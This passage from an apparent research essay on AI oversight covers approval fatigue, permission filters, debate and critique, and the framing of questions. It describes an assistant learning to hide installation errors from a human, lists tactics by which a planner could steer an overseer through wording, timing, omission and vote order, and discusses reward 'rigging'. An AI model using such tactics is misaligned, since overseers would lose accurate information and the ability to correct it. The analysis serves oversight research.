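Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also shows people relying less on approval as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,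 warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Stepping in after an action works only if people can undo it.

Fixed rules produce most permission requests, but Claude Code also stops on its own initiative to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to ask for approval before an action. Someone choosing between two approaches can't just click "yes", so habit may affect those answers less, but a conservative planner's questions would be more like the requests for approval.

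### When asking less is safer

Suppose a planner sends 1,000 queries, 10 of which concern harmful plans. An overseer who misses 30% of the harmful plans, the same rate at which people missed rare tools in the search, approves three of them.

Suppose a filter passes on only 200 of the queries and lets the planner go ahead with the rest. It drops the queries about 5% of the harmful plans, so on average 0.5 of those plans go ahead unseen. The overseer sees the other 9.5 and, with fewer queries to answer, misses only 10% of them, or 0.95. In total, 1.45 harmful plans go ahead instead of three. A 10% miss rate is plausible for an attentive person, since people overlook a clearly visible target in 5–10% of ordinary searches (Wolfe, 2022).

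More generally, let f be the share of harmful plans that the filter drops, m₁ the overseer's miss rate without the filter, and m₂ the miss rate among the plans that the filter passes on. Asking less is safer if

f + (1 − f) × m₂ < m₁.

With miss rates of 30% and 10%, this holds as long as the filter drops fewer than about 22% of the harmful plans.

The doubtful assumption is the fall from 30% to 10%. After filtering, harmful plans make up about 5% of the queries instead of 1%, which is still rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two letters that each appeared in 10% of displays, and still missed them 32% of the time they appeared. If the overseer improves as much as the example supposes, the lighter workload is a more likely reason than the change in rarity.

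The example can use measured error rates from Claude Code's automatic filter. The filter has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real ones that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. The table is for a hypothetical planner that sends whatever the filter flags to an overseer. With both stages, most of the queries are about harmful plans, so the overseer's miss rate is the 7% that Wolfe and colleagues found when half the displays contained a target. With the first stage alone, only about 10% of the queries are about harmful plans, and the overseer's miss rate stays at 30%.

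| Filter | Queries the overseer sees | Harmful plans never shown | Harmful plans approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented filter | 200 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 12 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 2.28 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93 | 0.66 | 2.8 | 3.46 |

The first stage filters out over 90% of the queries but few of the harmful plans. The result is still worse than using no filter, because the overseer gets no better at spotting the harmful plans that remain. These figures combine experiments on very different tasks, and the 17% comes from a sample of 52, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

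A filter can also make things worse if the overseer was already careful. If someone misses 10% of harmful plans when answering everything, and 5% of those a filter passes on, the filter helps only if it withholds less than about 5% of harmful plans. Anthropic accepts that its own filter is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no errors in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system referred all of its 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of its actions. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so it illustrates the condition but doesn't show that real reviewers meet it.

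In one experiment, asking people fewer questions did not improve their answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, which raised overreach from 39% to 70% of the requests, but this group blocked only 53.9% of it. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and saw about 11 requests each. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved every action, mostly because they approved overreach that their rules had referred to them.

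Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, and overreach was never rare. Many participants probably saw what the assistant was doing and didn't mind. In the group that approved everything, 88% allowed it to phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do. Fewer queries help an overseer who fails to notice a problem they would have objected to.

If overseers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a filter that only selects queries for them does little. Without a filter, they would miss 95% of harmful plans late in a session. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in that experiment. If it had instead passed those to testers who still missed 83% of them, about 85% of all the dangerous commands would have got through. People might look harder, though, if most requests were dangerous. If the filter blocks the commands outright, as Claude Code's normally does, only 11%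 get through. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that this still leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked.

Blocking outright also makes the planner avoid unfamiliar steps again, so people lose good novel plans as well as bad ones. These error rates all come from familiar kinds of programming work, so a filter may do worse on novel plans.

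### Other ways to keep the overseer alert

Dividing 1,000 queries among five people leaves each with 200, which reduces fatigue. Harmful plans are still just as rare, with about two in each person's 200. Having two people review every plan might catch more of them. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of harmful plans, both miss 9%, so an average of 0.9 of the ten harmful plans would get through. This takes 2,000 reviews and leads to more rejections of harmless plans.

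But people tend to miss the same things. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. If two overseers' misses overlapped to that degree, about 1.7 harmful plans would get through instead of 0.9. The overlap may be smaller between two people than between one person's two searches, but the experiments on pairs of searchers that Becker and colleagues cite had conflicting results on whether a second person reduces the effect of rarity.

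Rotation limits fatigue by replacing people before they tire. If the radiologists' recall fell steadily from 78% to 66%, it averaged 72% over 100 readings. Changing readers after 50 would raise the average to 75%, a modest gain. With plans, each new overseer also has to catch up on the background to the job.

Planting test cases among the questions makes harmful plans less rare in what the overseer sees. Airport security software already does something similar by projecting images of guns or explosives onto travellers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with known targets to 250 ordinary searches and gave feedback after each one. Students then found more of the real targets, with no clear increase in false alarms. An earlier method, which grouped the extra targets into bursts, also improved detection but raised false alarms, according to *Individual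 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

At the same ratio, 1,000 queries would need 200 fake plans, each with a harm realistic enough to be worth finding. The benefit may also be narrow. When all the planted targets were of one kind, Becker and colleagues found no improvement for the other kind. As in the burrito problem, planting plans that involve botulinum may not help the overseer notice ricin. Test cases also measure how many harmful plans the overseer misses, which people need to know before they can judge whether a filter would help.

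Ranking queries by severity lets the overseer see the most dangerous ones first, while still fresh. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Ranking takes none of the overseer's time, but, as in Arbital's example of the top 1,000 items, the overseer may never reach a harmful plan that the planner ranks too low. Moving a few randomly chosen queries from the bottom to the top would catch some of these plans, but the overseer would then review mostly harmless queries during some of their most attentive time.

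## Whether people can answer questions about plans they do not understand

An overseer who is rested, attentive and in no hurry can still give a bad answer about a novel plan. They may lack facts about what the plan would do, or have the facts but lack the concepts to see what follows from them. They may also understand the plan but have no settled preference about the outcome, so they have no answer to report.

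Yudkowsky's nanomachine burrito can go wrong in each of these ways. Suppose the machine leaves a residue that damages the liver after several years, and the planner's request doesn't mention it. The overseer knows they don't want liver damage but doesn't know about the residue. They would refuse if someone told them about it, which would take one sentence.

Suppose the planner does describe the residue, as part of a 10,000-page account of the machine's chemistry. The account contains every relevant fact, but the overseer can't work out from it that the burrito is dangerous. More detail would not help, because they lack the concepts needed to understand it.

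Finally, suppose the burrito is harmless and the overseer understands how the machine makes it. Afterwards the machine will stay in the kitchen and build whatever anyone in the house asks for. The overseer has never considered whether they would want to live with such a machine. They might say yes one day and no the next without being wrong about any fact.

### Guarantees that depend on the mentor

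The theorems about agents that ask for help offer little protection against these failures, because they only compare the agent with its mentor. Suppose a mentor would go ahead with each of 50 nanomachine plans, and each carries a 2% risk of catastrophe that the mentor can't see. The mentor has a 36% chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 50. An agent that copies the mentor exactly has the same chance, yet it has zero regret as Plaut and colleagues define it.

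The agent can also spread the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor wrongly accepts one nanomachine, the agent may use others like it without asking, and this counts as a success under the theorem. Cohen and Hutter's agent can likewise repeat harm that its mentor has caused.

These guarantees are more useful when the mentor recognises their own ignorance. The mentor only has to choose an action, so one who knows nothing about nanomachines can cook the burrito themselves, and the agent is then about as safe as a competent cook. The overseer of a conservative planner can also refuse the plan and fall back on cooking, but they have to realise that they should. The guarantees are least useful when the overseer wrongly believes they understand the plan.

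### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Facts the overseer lacks do more damage when an AI learns from the overseer's answers, because the AI can learn to produce results that look good to someone who lacks those facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and the AI learns to do what they prefer.

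In their main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The human sees only a log, and the assistant can hide a failure by adding a short instruction that suppresses error messages. Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5, and the human would subtract 1 more if they knew the assistant had hidden the failure.

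If the log says nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing the driver, which is worth 1, or it may have failed and hidden the error, which is worth −5. A human who thinks these equally likely values the silent log at −2. A log that openly reports the failure is worth −4, so silence looks better than an honest error message. If CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly, the assistant's options compare as follows:

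| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

An assistant trained on this human's feedback learns to hide errors, as Lang and colleagues confirmed with a simulated human. To prevent this, the human would have to be more than 83% sure that something failed when the log shows nothing.

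But a suspicious human causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the human is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the driver is the best choice, because it is worth 1 and trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. Stopping leaves a silent log, though, which the human values at −4.4. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

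Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if feedback favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must do at least one of these things. The proof assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the human, and that the human knows what they want and chooses fairly sensibly given what they believe. Missing facts are therefore enough to cause the problem.

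If the human reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, they could work out what a silent log is worth and the problem would disappear, but nobody knows exactly how a new planner behaves. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning system what the human sees and believes. This led to the best policy in three of their four test cases, one of them by luck. In the case where it failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the human's feedback could not show how they valued the difference.

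They also suggest letting the human question the AI about things the human can't see. This reverses the direction of a clarification request, and would help most when the planner already knows about the residue in the burrito. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure an AI reports what it knows.

### Checking facts with an AI's help

People can find many missing facts by looking for them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's AI system. The checkers had no special training but could search the web. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. An AI that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time.

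People were still more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority answer of the human checkers was right 71.3% of the time. Using people for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is encouraging for a planner that asks when it is unsure, as long as its confidence falls when its accuracy does.

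Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of checkers different parts of the AI's output. On the hard sentences, individual checkers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave no clear overall improvement, because people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Using the quotations and taking a majority vote of checkers on the hard sentences brought accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%.

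After the same pool of people had practised, their unaided accuracy over the whole set rose to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the hard sentences.

A planner that wants a sound answer should therefore show the overseer its evidence before its conclusion, or leave the conclusion out. This works only if evidence exists. It usually does for a sentence that Gemini writes, because someone has published something on the topic. But nobody has published the long-term effects of eating food made by a new kind of nanomachine. The planner and the overseer may both lack that information, and getting it would take an experiment.

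### Debate, advice and critique

When an overseer lacks the concepts needed to understand a plan, an AI could explain it to them, but they may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Its proponents hope that each system will expose the other's errors in terms the judge can follow.

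In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, before and after reading arguments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words.

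For comparison, some participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which was false in half the sessions. Carro and colleagues also worked out what groups would have decided by voting after a debate:

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
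| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

People who had read a debate did only moderately better than chance, which was 50%. Much of the 16-point improvement came from correcting false beliefs. Even in the best arrangement, people were wrong about a third of the time, though the questions had known answers and needed no technical reading. A group discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

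A planner that explains its own plan is closer to the single adviser than to a debate, and the single adviser didn't help. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers told the adviser which side to take. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The benefits were greatest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus.

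*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids the unfairness by letting an AI defend an answer it actually produced. A second AI, the critic, then agrees or disagrees with it. The judges were weaker AI models, not people, and the tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, where it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the single critique.

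In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking itself once it had a critique. In the successful combinations, the judge treated the critique as something to check. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input without understanding the rest of the program.

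Such a critique would help an overseer who lacks the concepts to understand a plan. A critic of the burrito plan might say that the residue will kill liver cells in a dish within a week. The overseer doesn't need to follow the chemistry to have someone run that test. If the critic instead objects with chemistry that the overseer can't follow, the overseer can only decide which AI to believe.

A group of experts may be able to assess some plans that no single expert could. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates how often an AI is correct, given enough answers from specialists who can each rule out one option but can't say which is right. People could use this to learn whether a planner is generally reliable on plans that nobody fully understands, but not whether a particular plan is safe.

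These methods belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. In the experiments, people choose between answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong. No one could mark answers about a truly novel plan this way, so it is hard to test whether the methods work on the questions a conservative planner would ask.

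### The burrito judge

In the comments on Arbital's list of open problems, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone could build a judge good enough for such questions. Their exchange began as a dispute about whether conservative concepts are needed at all.

Christiano proposed defining a burrito as anything that some real process, the burrito judge, would accept as one given enough time. An AI rewarded for satisfying the judge would then have good reason to make things that are definitely burritos. If the AI can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it will use that concept, and nobody has to design a conservative one for it. He saw no hope in the alternative, trusting an AI to extend the idea of a burrito correctly from examples.

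Yudkowsky thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than building the judge. A perfect judge would have to know about every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that no one could tamper with and that would detect even poisons its builders did not know about.

Christiano replied that the answer depends on how much more powerful the judge has to be than the burrito producer. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he thought it more likely, though not certain, that the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful. That would be feasible because the judge doesn't have to check everything. If it checks 1% of cases and uses 50 times the producer's resources on each, the checks increase total resource use by only 50%.

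He gave the judge further advantages. It can assess the steps of a plan before the producer takes them, examine the producer's computation and training, and change the training to make the computation easier to understand.

He also conceded that a more intelligent judge might still be deceived, because the producer may think of something that the judge doesn't happen to think of, and so expect to deceive it. For example, the producer could think of a poison that the judge would recognise immediately if the idea occurred to it. Christiano hoped that examining the producer's computation would reveal such ideas, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

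The checks in this proposal train the producer, so they don't stop every harmful plan. If ten plans out of 1,000 are harmful and the judge picks 1% at random, it will most likely see none of them. A producer that can't predict which plans the judge will pick still has reason to make all of them acceptable, but only if it has already learned what the judge would reject. That may be good enough when the harm is minor, such as a burrito with too much salt. If a plan could cause irreversible harm, the judge would have to check every time. If each check used 50 times the producer's resources, the whole job would then take about 50 times the resources it takes without checks.

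An unaided person can't be the judge either. People were less accurate than the AI on most of the sentences that Jain and colleagues asked them to check. Extra computing power doesn't make an overseer cleverer, but it can provide assistance such as critiques and experiments. Extra resources are therefore most useful for finding missing facts, less certain to help with missing concepts, and no help to someone who hasn't decided what they want.

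### Proofs that nobody has to follow

People can check a result without understanding the argument for it when the argument is a formal proof. A program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter how long the proof is or how strange its ideas are. The overseer still has to trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and understand the statement it has confirmed.

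The four-colour theorem shows why this is useful. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The statement is easy to understand, but the first accepted proof, from 1976, used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could realistically check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker verified in full.

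Engineers have done the same for working software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system do what their specification requires. The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Someone who relies on it needs to read the specification and the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

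Someone still has to state what the planner has to prove, so the burrito problem comes up again. A planner might prove that its burrito contains none of the 500 poisons on a list, but the burrito could still contain a poison that isn't on the list. The planner can't prove that the burrito is "safe to eat" until someone has defined safety in terms of molecules and the human body, and that definition would have to cover harms that nobody has thought of.

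A conservative concept might provide a better statement. The planner could try to prove that the burrito contains only substances found in the approved burritos, and none in a larger amount. This statement would exclude ricin without naming it, and an overseer could understand it without knowing how the nanomachine works. But it would not cover side effects, such as what the machine does once the burrito is finished.

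A proof is also about a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had proved important parts correct. The bugs came from false assumptions about the components around the proved parts. Descriptions of living bodies are far less complete than descriptions of computers, so a proof about how a burrito affects the person who eats it would rest on much less reliable assumptions.

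### Opinions on laws that do not exist

People often answer questions on which they can't have a preference. This limits an argument by Jain and colleagues that people should stay involved in overseeing AI because they are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. The argument assumes that the person has a preference.

George Bishop and his colleagues showed this in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). In surveys in and around Cincinnati, interviewers asked whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third of people gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter, a tenth or fewer gave one.

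Later surveys found the same behaviour at different rates. In 1995, *The Washington Post* asked Americans about the invented Act, and 43% gave an opinion, with 24% for repeal and 19% against. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of people in Britain also gave opinions on policies that didn't exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do this, while those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely.

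Sturgis and Smith concluded that people guessed what the question was probably about and answered in line with their general political views rather than at random. An overseer who is asked about "molecular finishing of prepared food" might likewise guess what the phrase means and give a sincere opinion about something other than the planner's proposal. An overseer who is interested in technology but knows little chemistry may be the most likely to answer.

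People in these surveys were asked a quick question and had no reason to prepare, while an overseer has time, can ask what the words mean, and is being asked about a real plan. These differences should prevent many baseless answers, but they won't give a preference about living with a nanomachine to someone who has never thought about it.

### Answers that depend on wording and order

Even people who understand the options may choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the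 same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one, under which 400 people would die.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the same effect, but it was about half as large as in the original.

Psychologists disagree about what the framing effect means. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found framing effects after removing such ambiguities. If Mandel is right, some apparent changes of preference are misunderstandings about facts, and a planner could prevent them with more exact wording.

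The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries and let them report the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes. The figure was about 73% among people who were first asked whether a Communist country should do the same for American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller difference, 55% against 75%. Klein and colleagues also replicated a version of the experiment.

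The people in that survey had conflicting preferences. They distrusted Communist reporters but also believed in treating both sides alike, and the earlier question brought the second to mind. An overseer thinking about the kitchen nanomachine may likewise value convenience but dislike the thought of a machine that can make anything. The overseer may answer based on convenience if the planner has just asked about a dishwasher, or based on the danger if it has just asked about locking up the bleach, and neither answer would be mistaken.

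A planner could exploit these effects deliberately, but they also arise unintentionally, because every question has some wording and some place in the order. Plaut and colleagues' theorems about asking for help assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, and this assumption fails if an overseer's answer depends on the previous question. The planner could restore the assumption by counting the wording and the previous questions as part of the input, but it would then have more features and so need more queries. It would also be learning which wording leads to which answer.

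### When the overseer says "I don't know"

Surveys suggest that an easy first step is to offer "I don't know" as an answer. In Bishop's surveys, asking people whether they had an opinion removed most of the baseless answers. But some people with a real opinion will say "I don't know" because it is easier. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, found that such options appealed most to people putting in little effort, and they doubted that the remaining answers were any better. This should matter less with an attentive overseer, who has a reason to try.

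An overseer also has to recognize when they don't know the answer. Carro and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after a debate from 0 to 100. Across their debate and group-discussion experiments combined, excluding people who answered a related question, 61.3% of answers were correct. Answers given with a confidence of 85 or more made up 27.6% of the total, and 75% of them were correct. More confident answers were therefore more reliable, but even these participants were right less often than they thought. If an overseer did equally well on 1,000 questions and said "I don't know" whenever their confidence was below 85, they would answer 276 and get 69 of those wrong. The planner would have to handle the other 724 without an answer.

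The formal models don't cover the case where an overseer answers "I don't know." In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor always responds with an action. A conservative planner is safer treating "I don't know" as a refusal than as permission, because permission would let it go ahead with the plans that people understand least. The planner can also ask why the overseer doesn't know, because different reasons call for different responses.

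If the overseer lacks a fact, the planner can look for it or propose a test, such as exposing liver cells to the residue. The test is a new plan that may need approval, but it should be easier to judge and less dangerous than the original. If the overseer lacks concepts, the planner can look for a way to do the job that the overseer can follow, find someone who understands the original plan, or prove a statement that the overseer accepts as sufficient.

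If the overseer has no settled preference, more information may not produce one. They may need to discuss the plan with other people it affects or try something similar but reversible, such as keeping the machine for a week. Until then, the planner shouldn't treat a yes to one version of the question as final. Asking the question in several ways would at least show whether the answer is stable, provided the planner doesn't stop at the first yes.

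Some plans will remain unclear after all this. Whether the planner should then refuse them depends on how many are harmful, how much damage those would do, and how much better the harmless ones are than a familiar alternative. Suppose again that 10 plans out of 1,000 are harmful and the overseer can't tell which. Refusing all 1,000 gives up 990 harmless plans, but it is still the better policy if a harmful plan does more than 99 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. A plan that might kill many people easily meets that condition. But nobody knows what share of truly novel plans would be harmful, so an overseer can't do this calculation precisely.

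Refusing plans the overseer can't understand loses almost nothing when the job is to make a burrito, since the planner can still cook one. But when no familiar treatment cures a disease, refusal means people keep dying of it. A comment on Arbital warns that a conservative AI remains at "a significant disadvantage" compared with one that isn't conservative. If people can choose between the two, a planner that refuses everything its overseer can't understand may lose its most valuable jobs to one that doesn't ask.

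## How the choice and wording of questions can steer the overseer

The planner decides what to ask the overseer, when to ask it and how to word it. In surveys, people's answers can depend on all three, even when nobody is trying to influence them. A planner that gains from a particular answer could search for the question most likely to produce it, and that question wouldn't have to contain anything false.

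### Ways to change an answer without lying

Suppose the planner scores higher if it uses its nanomachine, and the overseer would refuse the machine after a full account of it. The planner could still get a yes in several ways:

- It can choose which plans reach the overseer. If it has found forty ways to make dinner and submits only the three that use a nanomachine, the overseer can't pick any of the others.
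- It can choose what to show beside the plan. The machine looks better next to a burrito that takes nine hours than next to one from the shop on the corner.
- It can ask about a dishwasher first, so that the overseer has convenience in mind.
- It can word the question as if the main decision were already made. "Should the machine stay on after dinner or switch itself off?" takes the machine for granted.
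- It can describe the taste and the price and leave out the residue that damages the liver.
- It can wait until the overseer is tired, or until it has half built the machine and a refusal would waste the work.
- If there are several overseers, it can take the question to the one most likely to agree.

A careful overseer may notice loaded wording in a query, but plans and consequences that the query leaves out are much harder to notice. The timing of a query may also matter a great deal, and it doesn't show in the text. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers were less than a third as likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session as early in one. If that pattern holds for other requests, a planner could avoid many refusals just by asking late in a session.

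### When the order of questions picks the winner

Order can decide the outcome even when every overseer has firm preferences and answers honestly. Suppose three overseers choose between cooking a burrito, making it with a nanomachine and buying a takeaway. They rank the plans as follows:

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cook | Nanomachine | Takeaway |
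| B | Nanomachine | Takeaway | Cook |
| C | Takeaway | Cook | Nanomachine |

A and C prefer cooking to the nanomachine, A and B prefer the nanomachine to a takeaway, and B and C prefer a takeaway to cooking. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

The planner asks the group to choose between two plans, then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with cooking against takeaway, takeaway wins and then loses to the nanomachine. If it starts with cooking against the nanomachine, cooking wins and then loses to takeaway. If it starts with the nanomachine against takeaway, the nanomachine wins and then loses to cooking. The plan left out of the first question always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the final plan, which political scientists call agenda control.

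With a fourth plan, the group can end up with something that all of them like less than another plan on the list. Suppose there are two nanomachines. One dismantles itself after dinner and the other stays in the kitchen, and all three overseers prefer the first. Otherwise their rankings are as before. The planner asks three questions:

1. The self-dismantling machine or cooking? Cooking wins, with the votes of A and C.
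2. Cooking or takeaway? Takeaway wins, with the votes of B and C.
3. Takeaway or the machine that stays? The machine that stays wins, with the votes of A and B.

The group answers every question by an honest majority vote, but it ends up with a machine that no member prefers to the one the group rejected at the start.

This only works if the preferences form a circle. If one plan would beat each of the others in a direct vote, it wins in any order. If three overseers ranked three plans at random, their preferences would form a circle in one case out of 18. Real overseers often agree about what matters, which makes circles less likely, but a planner that chooses which plans to list can look for a set that produces one.

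A single overseer who compares plans in pairs and ranks them consistently is safe from this kind of agenda control. But an overseer may instead look at one plan at a time and approve the first that seems good enough. The order then determines which of the acceptable plans they approve. An overseer who would accept twelve of the forty dinners will get whichever of the twelve the planner mentions first.

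### Why a planner might steer without malice

A planner can steer its overseer in these ways without being hostile. As the first section explained, an AI that maximises its chance of success has, by default, a reason to influence any user whose replies affect that chance. In Yudkowsky's words, its designers have told it to "optimize the user", and each query gives it an opportunity to do so.

For example, suppose a planner has a 95% chance of serving dinner on time if it uses its nanomachine and an 80% chance if it cooks. The overseer approves the machine 40% of the time when the planner describes it plainly and 90% of the time when the description is flattering. If the overseer refuses, the planner cooks.

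The plain description gives an 86% chance of dinner on time (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80%), and the flattering one gives 93.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%). A planner that maximises this chance will choose the flattering description, because the wording affects the result just as the heat of the pan does. It will do this even though nobody has told it to deceive anyone and its goal doesn't mention the overseer.

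The incentive could also apply to a conservative planner's questions about itself, such as whether it still needs to ask before using a laser. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wants to improve itself will also, by default, want its programmers not to interfere.

Explanations raise the same problem. Arbital lists a separate open problem of how an AI can explain things to its programmers without treating the programmers as part of what it is maximising. If the planner's score depends on whether the overseer says they understood, an explanation that only seems clear to the overseer scores as well as one that is clear.

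When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about predicting the overseer's answers, Yudkowsky expected that a powerful search for plans people would approve could find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano thought a classifier could learn to recognise most instructions that a person would strongly object to. He agreed that something might go wrong if the plans had been optimised to get past the classifier, but thought this should never happen in a sensible design. It may be hard to avoid in a conservative planner, because offering the next-best plan after every refusal already selects, to a small degree, for plans that win approval.

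### Rigging

Steering becomes rigging when a learner gains, by its own measure, from pushing its estimate of people's preferences in a chosen direction. The term "rigging" comes from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which analyses agents that learn their goals while already acting on them.

Suppose the overseer wants either a bean burrito (R1) or one with a slow-cooked filling (R2), and the two are equally likely. The planner makes R1 well and R2 poorly, so serving R1 to someone who wants it is worth 1, serving R2 to someone who wants it is worth 0.4, and serving the wrong one is worth 0.

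A neutral question always reveals the truth. The planner then earns 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.70.

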